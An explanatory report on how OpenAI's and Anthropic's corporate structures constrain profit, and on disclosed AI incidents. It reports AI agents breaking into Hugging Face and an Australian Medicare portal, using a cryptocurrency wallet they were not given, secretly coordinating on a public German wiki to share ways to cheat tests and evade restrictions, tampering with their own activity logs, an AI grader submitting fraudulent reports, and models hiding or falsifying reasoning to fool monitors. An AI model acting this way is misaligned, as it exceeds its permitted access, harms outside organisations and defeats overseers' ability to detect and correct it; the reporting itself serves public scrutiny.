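OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual company structures to keep profit from determining how they build AI. The signatories of the June 2024 letter did not think such "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough. To restrain a company, a structure has to give someone with no share in its profits the legal power to block a decision. That person also has to learn of the decision in time and be able to keep it blocked when investors and staff object.

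### Who can remove whom

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders who want higher profits can therefore replace a board that holds back a product.

A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a business. It has no shareholders, and its directors must serve its charitable purpose. They usually choose their own successors, so investors cannot vote them out.

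A capped-profit company limits how much its investors can get back. For example, an investor who put in $10 million under a cap of 100 times the investment could receive at most $1 billion, and the charity would get anything above that. Until returns approach the cap, investors have as much reason to want more profit as they would in a company without a cap.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors may pursue that purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' financial interests, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). This protects directors who give up some profit for safety but does not require them to give up any particular amount. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough holding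 can sue directors who neglect the purpose, so members of the public cannot.

A company can also give a special share to a trust, whose trustees choose some of the directors but do not run the company.

| Form | Who chooses and removes the directors | What the directors must serve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | The company and its shareholders |
| Nonprofit parent | Usually the existing directors | The charitable purpose |
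| Capped-profit company | Whoever controls it; at OpenAI, the nonprofit | The controller's purpose, with a ceiling on investors' returns |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, unless the charter gives someone else the power | A balance of profit, the people affected and the public purpose |
| Company with a trust that elects directors | Trustees, for the seats their share controls | The same duties as the other directors |

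### Altman's removal and return

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled a capped-profit company. The directors had no duty to increase profits, and Sam Altman had helped design the arrangement to shield OpenAI's work from market pressure, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A majority of the board could remove any director without warning.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, giving him no more than ten minutes' notice. It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Three days later Microsoft, which owned a minority stake and had no seat on the board, announced that it was hiring Altman and several colleagues for a new research team. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board resigned. Altman returned on 22 November. Of the directors who had dismissed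 him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the new board.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned its decision. But people with no vote on the matter forced its reversal in five days. The directors could not run OpenAI without its staff, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat of mass resignation believable. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

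The crisis is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous product. The directors never said they were stopping one, and according to an internal memo, "malfeasance" was not the reason for the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, did not explain until May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about OpenAI's safety processes. Investigators hired by the new board concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI released no written report. Employees could have objected to a popular leader's dismissal without a clear reason even if they had owned no shares. Toner also said that many feared retaliation if they did not support him. A board that published an alarming test result might have kept more of its staff.

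### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI next planned to separate its business from the nonprofit board's control. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now ran a competing AI company, asked a federal court in November 2024 to block the change. He argued that it violated the terms on which he had donated $44 million.

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees also asked the court to hear them, represented by Lawrence Lessig, who had represented the group behind the June 2024 letter. They told the court that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots, and one accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he knew of the company's non-disparagement agreements. Their evidence mattered legally because a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and former staff could describe what OpenAI had told people its purpose was.

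OpenAI dropped the plan to remove the nonprofit's control on 5 May 2025. The employees may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI was also facing Musk's lawsuit and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object.

In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft 27 per cent, and the cap on profits disappeared. In return for permission, the two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, has checked one by one. The most important for safety are these:

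- Only the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- When directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can require safety measures and halt the release of a model.
- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or to create new shares that vote on directors.

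These terms are stricter on safety than those of a normal public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh safety against profit. The campaigners still considered the restructuring "a major loss for the public", because the original structure had given the nonprofit more control.

Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. On 18 May the jury found that he had sued after the deadline set by the statute of limitations, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. The trial also did not examine whether OpenAI's technology is dangerous, because the judge had excluded the subject of existential risk.

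### How the nonprofit has used its safety powers

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified at the trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had held up other models by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said that nobody at the company had pushed back.

Kolter's account of the delays is the best evidence that a special structure has slowed a frontier AI company. But it does not show how long the delays lasted, how much they cost or which dangers prompted them. It also does not show what would happen if the company resisted a delay, because the company did not resist these.

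Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time, and the campaigners found no public sign that the nonprofit had given them staff to help oversee the company. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told the committee about earlier failures to contain its agents before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Almost everyone on the nonprofit's board also sits on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The campaigners are not neutral, since they opposed the restructuring from the start, but OpenAI could answer many of their doubts by publishing the committee's contract with the company.

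The agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who, like Kolter, would sit only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation chose the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he also joined the safety committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He kept a post as an adviser at the US government's AI standards centre but will not take part in its work on OpenAI or on evaluating models.

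Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports that Christiano said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on a path that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A company that wanted only a compliant board would be unlikely to have chosen him. He can read technical evidence that other directors might have to take on trust, and if he resigned, the public would notice the warning. But he is one member of a committee, and his appointment does not show that the others share his view or would vote with him.

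### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust holds one Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees choose their own successors.

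The share prospectus of October 2026 added a second special share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds one Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot reduce that percentage, so the Class A shares sold to the public can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the vote.

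A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, so the other shareholders decide. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days, so five would have to leave. After that, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and outside investors would need longer to replace the ones they elect.

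The founders' share protects Anthropic from investors, but the company still has a profit motive. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the November offer price of $83. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion in stock whose value depends on Anthropic's success.

### A disputed release at Anthropic

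Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn billions of dollars. After an alarming test, the four directors the trust elected want to hold it back, but shareholders want it released.

If the four directors vote together, they win four to three. Anthropic's executives then have to follow the board's decision, and the same majority could dismiss a chief executive who refused. The trustees could not dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, because they act only by choosing and removing directors.

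On paper, shareholders would have few ways to overrule the trust's directors. They cannot remove those directors, and the founders, if united, can outvote them on the other three seats. Even if the founders sided with the shareholders, the two groups could replace only the three directors who were already outside the majority. A lawsuit would also be difficult, since directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh safety against profit. The company had warned investors in its prospectus that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

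*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), describes how in early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, and Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break ties. If the board had split three to three on whether to release the model, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have decided. If the tie-breaking rule survived the share sale, the trustees' majority depends on their keeping all four seats filled.

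The trustees might also lose their nerve or change their minds, and they can remove directors who insist on the halt, so their independence from management matters as much as their votes. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left the trust in 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, The Information reported. His departure left only three trustees until Anthropic announced a replacement in October. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason not to anger its managers, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he had been lenient as a trustee.

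Investors might instead try to abolish the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the share sale, that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. Such a rule is sensible because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise make foolish decisions indefinitely, but it also lets investors remove the restraint when it costs them the most money. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders oppose.

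The seriousness of this weakness depends on whose votes count. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counts towards the supermajority, investors cannot reach it without them, and the trust would be safe as long as the founders supported it. If the rule counts only shares with a financial stake, a few large investors could have a great deal of influence. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier charter also required 75 per cent of the board to approve any amendment to its provisions on the trust. On a board of seven that means six votes, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have to agree. But loops notes that the mechanism for dissolving the trust must be in a separate trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

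Financial pressure and staff could also reverse the halt without a vote, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. Many Anthropic employees own shares, and they could threaten to join a rival if a long halt lowered the share price. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then offered about 956 million new shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion before costs (Anthropic, 2026). The company could probably afford a halt of a few months. If a halt lasted for years, it might have to raise more money or renegotiate its contracts, and investors and suppliers could make the release a condition of their help.

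### Google DeepMind inside an ordinary company

Google DeepMind has no comparable structure. It belongs to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, and Alphabet's executives and directors have the final say over its models. Nobody there has a separate power, like that of OpenAI's safety committee, to stop a release without regard to shareholders' interests. Alphabet's founders hold shares with extra votes, but those shares are meant to preserve the founders' control, not to protect a public mission.

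Alphabet has no special structure to restrain the profit motive, but its managers could still choose caution in a dispute over releasing a model. Directors of an ordinary company have wide discretion, and a harmful model could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Google's advertising business also means it can pay its bills even if one AI model never goes on sale. A rich company with no special structure might therefore find it easier to delay a release than a company whose trustees favour delay but whose contracts depend on rapid growth.

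The companies' conduct does not clearly show that special structures lead to greater caution. OpenAI still had its nonprofit board and capped-profit company when it gave testers one week to examine GPT-4o. Google DeepMind had neither when it set a threshold for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI has not done. These are only two decisions, and the companies differ in many other ways that could explain the contrast.

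### The case for special structures

Defenders can reasonably say that these structures were never meant to work alone. They keep investors from voting out a cautious board, and they give directors legal cover for decisions that cost money. A safety-minded director at an ordinary company has neither protection. The structures also let people outside management ask questions, and Kolter's testimony suggests that questions alone have delayed some models.

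Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients in November 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised Anthropic on the trust, told Big Technology that she supported such experiments but could imagine a similar crisis there, in an article TheWrap published as *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. At the time, the trust had chosen only one of the five directors, but it has much more formal power now. No conflict between the directors it chose and the founders over a release has become public. This may mean that they agree, that they settle their differences privately, or that the directors do not press their objections.

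The letter's third premise is only that special structures are insufficient, and the evidence supports it. OpenAI's board had full legal control in 2023 but could not keep its decision in force for even a week. Still, the delays Kolter described suggest that the structures are of some use. OpenAI's restructuring agreements require the company to report every year on its progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to include when and how the safety committee used its authority, which would let outsiders see whether the committee has ever stopped a release that managers wanted.

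## Claims of undisclosed danger and what checks on them found

A board or trust can hold back a dangerous model only if somebody tells its members about the danger in time. The fourth premise of the June 2024 letter was that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share what they know. The signatories gave no example, but several have become public since, most in the summer and autumn of 2026.

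### Four kinds of secret

An AI company can keep back four kinds of information about danger:

- **An incident** is something that has already happened, such as a model breaking into another firm's computers. The victim may have its own records, so outsiders can sometimes discover an incident without the company's help.
- **A capability** is something a model can do. Until the company releases the model, hardly anyone outside can test it.
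- **A weakness in safeguards** is a fault in the filters, barriers or monitoring that should keep a model under control. Publishing it before repairing it could help attackers, so a company may have good reason to tell only a regulator at first.
- **An internal estimate of risk** is the company's own judgement of how likely its models are to do serious harm. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the estimate is right, but they can compare it with what executives say in public.

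A company may also fail to report a danger because nobody there has noticed it. The signatories were complaining about concealment, but an unnoticed danger can do just as much damage as a hidden one. Better protection for whistleblowers would not help, because employees cannot report what none of them has seen. When judging a company's candour, it therefore helps to separate how long it took to notice an incident from how long it then took to tell anyone.

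### Two incidents from 2022 and 2023

Daniel Kokotajlo complained that Microsoft had tested Bing in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and he was largely right. The tests took place in 2022, and some OpenAI employees believed the tests involved GPT-4, then unreleased. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed to the newspaper that they had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

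The public did not learn of the tests for about a year and a half. Kokotajlo knew of them only second-hand, and outsiders could not check his account until Microsoft looked again at its own records. The episode shows that a company's first denial can be wrong, but not that the tests hurt anyone.

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details from staff discussions about its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told employees and the board about the breach, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government. OpenAI later said it had dealt with the incident.

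In this case OpenAI knew about a break-in and chose not to disclose it publicly for more than a year. It is less clear that the public was in danger, since the stolen material belonged to the company. Some employees worried that a foreign government could steal more valuable secrets in a similar way, and outsiders could not weigh that risk without knowing about the break-in.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

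Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its servers while OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found that their own agents were responsible, and OpenAI (2026) said so publicly on 21 July.

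The public learned of OpenAI's part in the intrusion ten days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but only one day after the investigators made the connection. OpenAI failed to notice the intrusion sooner, though it did not conceal it once it understood what had happened.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, admits that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the security team began investigating a related breakdown, but the leaders in charge either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. They repaired the damage and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

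The letter's signatories were concerned with information that managers keep from the public, but in this case some employees had information that did not reach the managers who could have stopped the tests. A reporting channel to the board or a regulator might have helped, but only if the people who saw the message board in May had recognised it as dangerous.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had run the test without the protections it uses for public products, in order to measure the models' full abilities, and that its monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not cover the test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which its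 more capable models use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

### Who checked OpenAI's account

Hugging Face and three outside researchers could check what OpenAI said. Hugging Face had its own logs and published a technical account on 29 July. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' activity and reasoning. Their 91-page report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The researchers found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 went on to take part in the attack.

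In July, OpenAI wrote that the models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test. Outside researchers at METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make the answers look legitimate. OpenAI's August account likewise describes agents that continued the attack after they had the answers. METR and Redwood also found that the agents had tampered with records of their own actions, which makes cheating harder for supervisors to discover.

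But OpenAI decided what the researchers could examine. Their review covered only 7 to 13 July and left out a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. They had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR depend on the companies' goodwill for future access. METR itself called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent.

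Both judgements have some merit. The researchers had enough access to change the public account of the agents' behaviour, which few outsiders had done before at an AI company, but not enough to establish whether similar incidents had happened at other times.

### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had in fact used another message board outside the company. From mid-May they made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers that anyone could edit, where they shared ways to cheat on tests and avoid restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They gave their findings to Reuters, which published the story on 4 September.

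Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, according to a Reuters story that NDTV carried as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. The researchers found some circumstantial support in the website's public records, which showed that visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI had looked at the pages and that the agents' activity then stopped abruptly.

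OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after the story appeared but did not say when it had found out, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It said it had not announced the incident because it was similar to cases it had already shared, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. This is a reasonable argument about severity, since the site was open to everyone and the agents had not needed to break in. It is weaker as an argument about public interest, because the second case showed that agents coordinating in secret was not a single accident, as people who had heard only about Hugging Face might have thought.

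A more serious allegation remains unresolved. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into the wider pattern but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Only people with access to the company's internal messages could settle the matter. OpenAI did not address in that reply the separate claim that officials had known about the wiki for weeks.

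Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, said that he and his colleague Greg Casar asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events. But the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days and sometimes within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, so the public could not tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

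The wiki incident did far less damage than the Hugging Face attack, but it better supports the letter's fourth premise. The company apparently knew of an incident, no US law required it to tell the public, and it stayed silent until outsiders found the evidence. The outsiders could find that evidence only because the agents had left their messages on a public website.

### The Australian Medicare portal

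On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. The delay had three parts:

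| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not recorded the breach, or did so late in this period, during a review of billions of training and test runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 days | The government confirmed the breach and prepared its announcement |

OpenAI's main failure of candour was therefore the delay of at least 29 days. That was a long time to leave another organisation unaware of a hole in its systems, even though a company may reasonably want to check its facts before it contacts a foreign government. OpenAI eventually reported a "security vulnerability" by email to an address for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about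 it nine days after it arrived. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Australia could check much of OpenAI's account independently because the agent had entered a government computer. Services Australia confirmed the weakness, and the government began a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency. The agent had reached non-public files, which OpenAI said contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI also said it had found no sign of access to patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". Marles also said the agents' visits to three other Australian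 websites appeared entirely normal.

The detailed timeline is public because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked the government for its correspondence. An ordinary citizen has no comparable procedure for requesting a private AI company's internal emails. Readers can learn from the documents when OpenAI told Australia, but not why it waited.

### The 19 cases that OpenAI published

*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to disclose more after the wiki story and published six reports on 17 September under a new framework. By 16 October, its disclosure page listed 19 cases. The earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October, but most happened in May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the four newest cases, all from June. OpenAI learned of three of them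 only in August or September, and it rated two as critical.

In one of the critical cases, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning. A separate AI model that was grading the task did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem. In another of the June cases, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. OpenAI discovered this about three months later.

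These disclosures are fairly credible because they embarrass the company that made them. They are not a random sample, though, because OpenAI searched its own records, decided which events counted and wrote the descriptions. The 6 October case, in which an automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings, matters because companies increasingly rely on AI to check AI.

The list is probably incomplete. In mid-September a person briefed on the matter estimated that OpenAI had found about two dozen incidents and that the number was still growing, according to Știrile ProTV's *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*, a Romanian account of Guardian reporting. OpenAI said its review would take months and that it had notified dozens of outside organisations. The gap between 19 cases and two dozen does not prove concealment, because one report might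 cover several events, or OpenAI might be waiting for an affected organisation to repair its systems.

Disclosure has become somewhat faster. People waited about four months to hear of the hospital data, but the October case was public within ten days. If OpenAI keeps to that pace, its new framework will have corrected one of the faults the wiki exposed.

Ranking companies by the number of incidents they publish would be a mistake, because it would penalise honest companies that search their records carefully and so find more. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, recalls that Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. Anthropic acknowledged that those models had been running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. OpenAI's longer list may reflect more misbehaviour, more testing, a better search or all three.

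### Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2"

In its risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic described a capability, an internal estimate of risk and a weakness in its testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic had an unreleased system it called Model 2, which performed noticeably better than its Mythos model on many internal tasks. Staff used both models heavily to write code, run agents and generate data. Anthropic said it often trains exploratory models and had no plan to release this one.

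The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure further improvements once models scored nearly full marks.

Anthropic published this information, which a secretive company would have withheld. But outsiders could not test Model 2, and Anthropic gave no numbers for "very low" and "low", so a reader cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. The estimate is also harder to trust because Anthropic says its measurements are getting worse.

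A company can still use a model that it has decided not to sell. Anthropic, for example, relied on Model 2 for its own research while the public had no access to it. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who was lead author on the September paper on intelligence explosions, told reporters that models inside the companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing. He said that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

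### What insiders told Axios in November

The broadest recent claim about hidden danger appeared on 24 November 2026 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

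The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could find technical solutions, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and offer outsiders only limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. Researchers warned that even internal use carries risks, according to Business Today. The intrusion into Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI, is an earlier example of such a risk.

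The insiders gave two technical reasons for their concern. The first is that more capable models are better at earning rewards in training without doing the work, and some bypass safety restrictions when cheating earns a higher score. The second is that the newest models show less of the written reasoning they produce before answering or acting, which staff have used to catch dangerous plans early. According to the sources, some hide this reasoning entirely or write a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that if developers keep making models smarter, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

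Employees with direct knowledge of the matter also feared that executives would put profits before safety. Several said their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the hardest safety work is still ahead, and that the company may hold back even when this costs it money. The spokesperson pointed to a delay in pretraining a recent model. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputed that stronger models exist or that the companies have had trouble controlling them. The executives have partly agreed with the insiders in public. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had written in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

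### How much of the Axios report other evidence supports

The claim that the companies hold back stronger models is well established. Anthropic described Model 2 in August, and OpenAI said that an internal research model it never meant to release led the attack on Hugging Face. Unreleased models have also produced mathematical proofs that outsiders can read. Nobody outside the companies has compared the models that insiders were discussing in November with public ones, so it is harder to say how far ahead they are.

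OpenAI's own data support the concern about rewards. Its researchers reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack and found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during the run, and that the training had reinforced them. OpenAI says it has corrected most of the reward problems it has observed, but a model can learn to cheat from only a few uncorrected flaws.

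There is also good evidence that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's tests of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the model's reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour, as Nolan reported in September. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that these models are becoming harder to oversee. There is less evidence that models write deliberately misleading reasoning. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents altered records of their actions, but their reasoning often described those actions honestly enough for investigators to reconstruct the events.

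Monitoring can also fail because of flaws in the tools. METR reported in October that the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents had gaps. To its credit, OpenAI had given METR access to look for them, but the finding means a company may honestly report seeing no misbehaviour when some has occurred.

Outsiders cannot confirm how widespread the insiders' views are. Mills's two dozen sources are a large number for a news story but a very small share of two companies that employ thousands, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of them work on safety teams. The fear about profits is a prediction of what executives will do, and their record so far is mixed. OpenAI paused some training in August and, according to Gioino, again in September after another escape from a test environment. Amodei publicly confirmed Anthropic's training delay six days after the Axios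 report.

### Verdicts on the claims

A claim counts as confirmed here if the company admitted it or independent records establish it. Outsiders' inability to check a claim is not evidence for or against it.

| Verdict | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India without the safety board's review | Microsoft's later admission |
| Confirmed | A hacker entered OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and the public was not told | Press reporting and OpenAI's acknowledgement |
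| Confirmed | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Accounts by both companies, METR and Redwood |
| Confirmed | OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told Australia | Documents tabled in parliament |
| Confirmed | OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models stronger than their public ones | Both companies' statements |
| Partly supported | OpenAI knew about the German wiki for weeks and kept quiet | Unnamed insiders and website records; OpenAI has given no date |
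| Partly supported | OpenAI's 19 cases happened as it describes them | Admissions against its own interest, but OpenAI chose and described the cases |
| Partly supported | The newest models are hard to control and hide their reasoning | Incidents and tests involving other models, including Astra |
| Uncheckable from outside | OpenAI's legal advisers resisted a wider investigation | Four unnamed sources against the company's denial |
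| Uncheckable from outside | Anthropic's misalignment risk is "low" | The company's own judgement, without a number |
| Uncheckable from outside | Many employees think the strongest models cannot be released safely | More than two dozen unnamed sources; no survey of staff |
| Uncheckable from outside | Executives will put profit before safety | A prediction, with mixed evidence from past decisions |

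## What outside assessors say of the companies' safety practices

Several groups grade AI companies on safety without access to their internal records. They work mainly from what the companies publish, so they can check some of the insiders' claims much better than others. For instance, they can see whether a company has promised to stop a dangerous model, but not whether managers gave the testers enough time.

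### Who grades the companies, and how

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, grades the promises AI companies make about safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how much risk it accepts, how it reduces risk and who makes the decisions. The paper supports each score with quotations from the framework and an explanation, so a company or another expert can dispute it line by line. It does not examine whether the companies kept their promises.

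The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected company documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June, and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades in each domain, then averages the six domains equally.

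A third group measures only how much companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data sources to a model's economic effects. The researchers asked companies to write transparency reports and let them clarify their practices before finalizing the scores. Six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, wrote no report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves, with some help from AI agents. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to take part.

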